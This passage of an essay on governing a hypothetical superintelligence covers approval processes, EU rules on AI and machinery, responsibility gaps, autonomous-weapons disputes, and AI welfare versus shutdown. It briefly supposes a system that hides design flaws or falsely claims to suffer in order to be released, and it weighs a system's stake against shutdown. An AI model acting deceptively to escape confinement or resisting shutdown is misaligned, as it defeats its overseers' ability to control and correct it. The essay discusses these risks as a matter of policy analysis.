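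The staff could choose who approves a task based on how far its effects might reach. Their own safety committee could approve a heat sink, and a national regulator with its own experts could decide on a sealed experiment. If a product might spread across borders, other governments should be able to examine the evidence and object before the product leaves the enclosure. Reviewers would need some evidence that didn't come from the AI system, and they would need to be able to refuse approval without losing their jobs. Some designs might be too dangerous to show to many reviewers, and keeping them secret would make all this harder.

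Permission also matters because a successful first use could give a few people enormous power. Alt and colleagues expect robots to concentrate wealth, because only a few very large companies can afford the factories and service networks that a fleet needs. They also think robots could make coups easier, since a coup today needs willing soldiers. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. Somebody almost certainly will if the plot needs 1,000 people, but if it needs only ten people and a robot army, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody will.

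There is also an argument for concentrating power. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider a future in which almost anyone could build a weapon that destroys humanity. People might then be safer if one actor had enough power to stabilise the world, which resembles the case for a pivotal act. But everyone else would depend on that actor's good will. To avoid this dependence, an authority would have to impose its conditions while the laboratory still had to obey them. For example, it could grant permission that expires and give the shutdown controls to several people who don't work for the laboratory.

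### What the law requires in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest product rules on "high-risk" systems, but these rules don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay partly to technical standards that weren't ready.

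European legislators also decided to regulate AI in machines mainly through machinery law. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its general health and safety requirements will apply from that date, but the European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add the requirements for high-risk AI. Manufacturers may therefore have to work without the AI requirements for up to about eighteen months.

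These rules would fit the chip machine badly even without the delay. The amendment limits the term "safety component" to AI meant by its provider to prevent or reduce danger, and excludes AI that only automates a job. The term would cover a vision system that stops a machine when it detects a person, but not a superintelligence that only designed the machine. European machinery law also exempts machines built specially for research and used temporarily in a laboratory, so it might not cover the staff's first trial at all. Alt and colleagues add that nobody has good technical ways to provide the monitoring and oversight that the AI Act will require for robots.

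On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. An auditor could usefully question the staff's safety argument, but the accord is voluntary and has no legal force. The staff would still have to obey ordinary laws on workplace safety, poisons and pollution. Those laws cover known kinds of harm and generally don't address whether the designer can be trusted.

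### Who answers for the harm

Suppose the staff build the machine and it poisons a town. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn can create a "responsibility gap". People normally blame someone only for what that person could foresee and control. If a machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned for itself, its makers and operators may have been unable to foresee or control it.

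Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). If an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, he argued, it may be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned that the weapon was unpredictable, or the officer, who didn't control its choice of target. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that armies shouldn't use such weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

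The obvious reply is that people are responsible for deploying something they know they can't predict. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a street doesn't know whom it will attack, but is still plainly to blame. Likewise, the staff know that their system is unverified. Their ignorance doesn't excuse them, because it was a reason not to build the machine.

This reply works better against reckless staff than against careful ones. If careful staff ran every reasonable test, got permission from a legitimate authority and were unlucky, they would have to answer for the decision to take the risk, but they might deserve no more blame than a doctor whose patient dies of a rare reaction.

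The town could still deserve compensation. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism, the kind of view Frick holds, can't explain why. The law can require payment anyway. A revised European directive on product liability, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defects even if they weren't careless. But it generally excuses a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That might be true of any flaw a superintelligence had hidden. Before authorising the machine, a government could remove this excuse and make the laboratory set money aside, although no fund could compensate anyone for extinction.

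Blame can also fall on the person with the least power to prevent an accident. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software hadn't recognised her correctly, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment. A technician who watches the chip machine's controls could be blamed in the same way unless the laboratory records beforehand who decided to build the machine and who had the power to stop it.

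### What autonomous weapons have shown

Armies already use weapons that pick out targets with little human help. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, and its operators had very little time to overrule it. A British inquiry found several causes, including overly broad criteria for identifying missiles, weaknesses in the operators' training and a probable fault in the jet's identification signal. People were responsible for most of these causes, but different people for each one, which made it hard to divide responsibility for the deaths.

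Developers and governments were still arguing in 2026 about how to divide authority over the use of AI. In February, the US Defense Department wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop two restrictions, one of which barred the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons. He wrote in a public statement that leading AI systems weren't yet reliable enough for such weapons, though he thought they might eventually be important for national defence. Department officials answered that the law, rather than a supplier, should set the limits.

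OpenAI then reached its own agreement with the department. According to the part OpenAI published, its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where the law or department policy requires human control. The government therefore decides how much this restriction covers. The department's 2023 policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but doesn't require a person to approve each attack.

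Under Anthropic's approach, the developer takes on more of the responsibility for judging whether its system is good enough. A public warning like Amodei's also makes a responsibility gap harder to claim, because an army that used the system anyway could hardly say it had no way of knowing the danger.

In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller reply to Sparrow that whether a weapon distributes risk fairly matters more than whether anyone can be blamed for its mistakes. They think some autonomous weapons could distribute risk fairly. For example, a weapon that made fewer mistakes than soldiers might protect civilians even if nobody deserved blame for the remaining mistakes. This standard is reasonable when people can measure how often a weapon makes mistakes. But the staff can't measure how often a superintelligence that behaves well in trials will turn against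 them, so they couldn't show that their machine met the standard.

### What people might owe the system

If the staff's superintelligence can suffer, it could be a victim as well as a danger. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), by Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious in the near future. Sceptics such as the neuroscientist Anil Seth think consciousness may depend on being alive, in which case making a computer more intelligent wouldn't bring it closer to being conscious.

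Sceptics are also right to distrust a system's reports about its feelings. A model that learned from human writing would produce sentences about pain whether or not it felt any. An untrustworthy system could claim to suffer to get the staff to let it out.

Even if the system can feel, nobody knows whether a year of answering questions on sealed computers would be pleasant, unbearable or neither. Its willingness to work would be weak evidence of consent, because its developers trained it to be willing. The staff could still take simple precautions, such as letting it decline tasks, provided that declining gave it no extra influence over the outside world. Bostrom and colleagues warn in their policy paper that competition could erode even modest protections for artificial minds, since places that enforced them would be at a disadvantage.

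If the system had an absolute right to keep running, people would lose one of their main protections against it. Quarantine is a better guide, because it lets people confine someone with a dangerous infection who has done nothing wrong, but requires them to treat that person decently and release them once the danger has passed. The staff could likewise pause the system, save a copy and restart it if they ever became able to establish its aims. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. A saved copy makes shutdown less like death, but someone could steal the copy.

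The system might also create other minds while checking its plans. To predict how people would respond to the new chips, it could simulate them in such detail that the simulated people had feelings. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls harming such minds "mind crime". Simulating one hour in a town of 1,000 people a million times would produce about 114,000 years of experience, some of it in towns where the machine had gone wrong. Someone who gave only a 1 in 1,000 chance that these people felt anything would still expect about 114 years of real experience.

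Calculations like this may let almost any remote possibility dominate a decision, but the staff can avoid most of this problem with little effort. A simulator of pumps, gases and silicon doesn't need any people in it, and the staff could require forecasts of human behaviour to use statistics about groups instead of detailed simulations of minds.

Deliberately simulating human brains would be harder to defend, as in the proposal to run thousands of copies of the best thinkers to work on alignment. Accurate copies would have a stronger claim to moral status than any other software, because they would reproduce whatever in the original brains gives rise to thought and feeling, unless feeling depends on a living body. The original thinkers could agree to be copied, but they probably could not agree on behalf of copies who would wake up to work they couldn't leave. People who trusted the copies'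 judgement with humanity's safety would also find it hard to dismiss the copies' objections.
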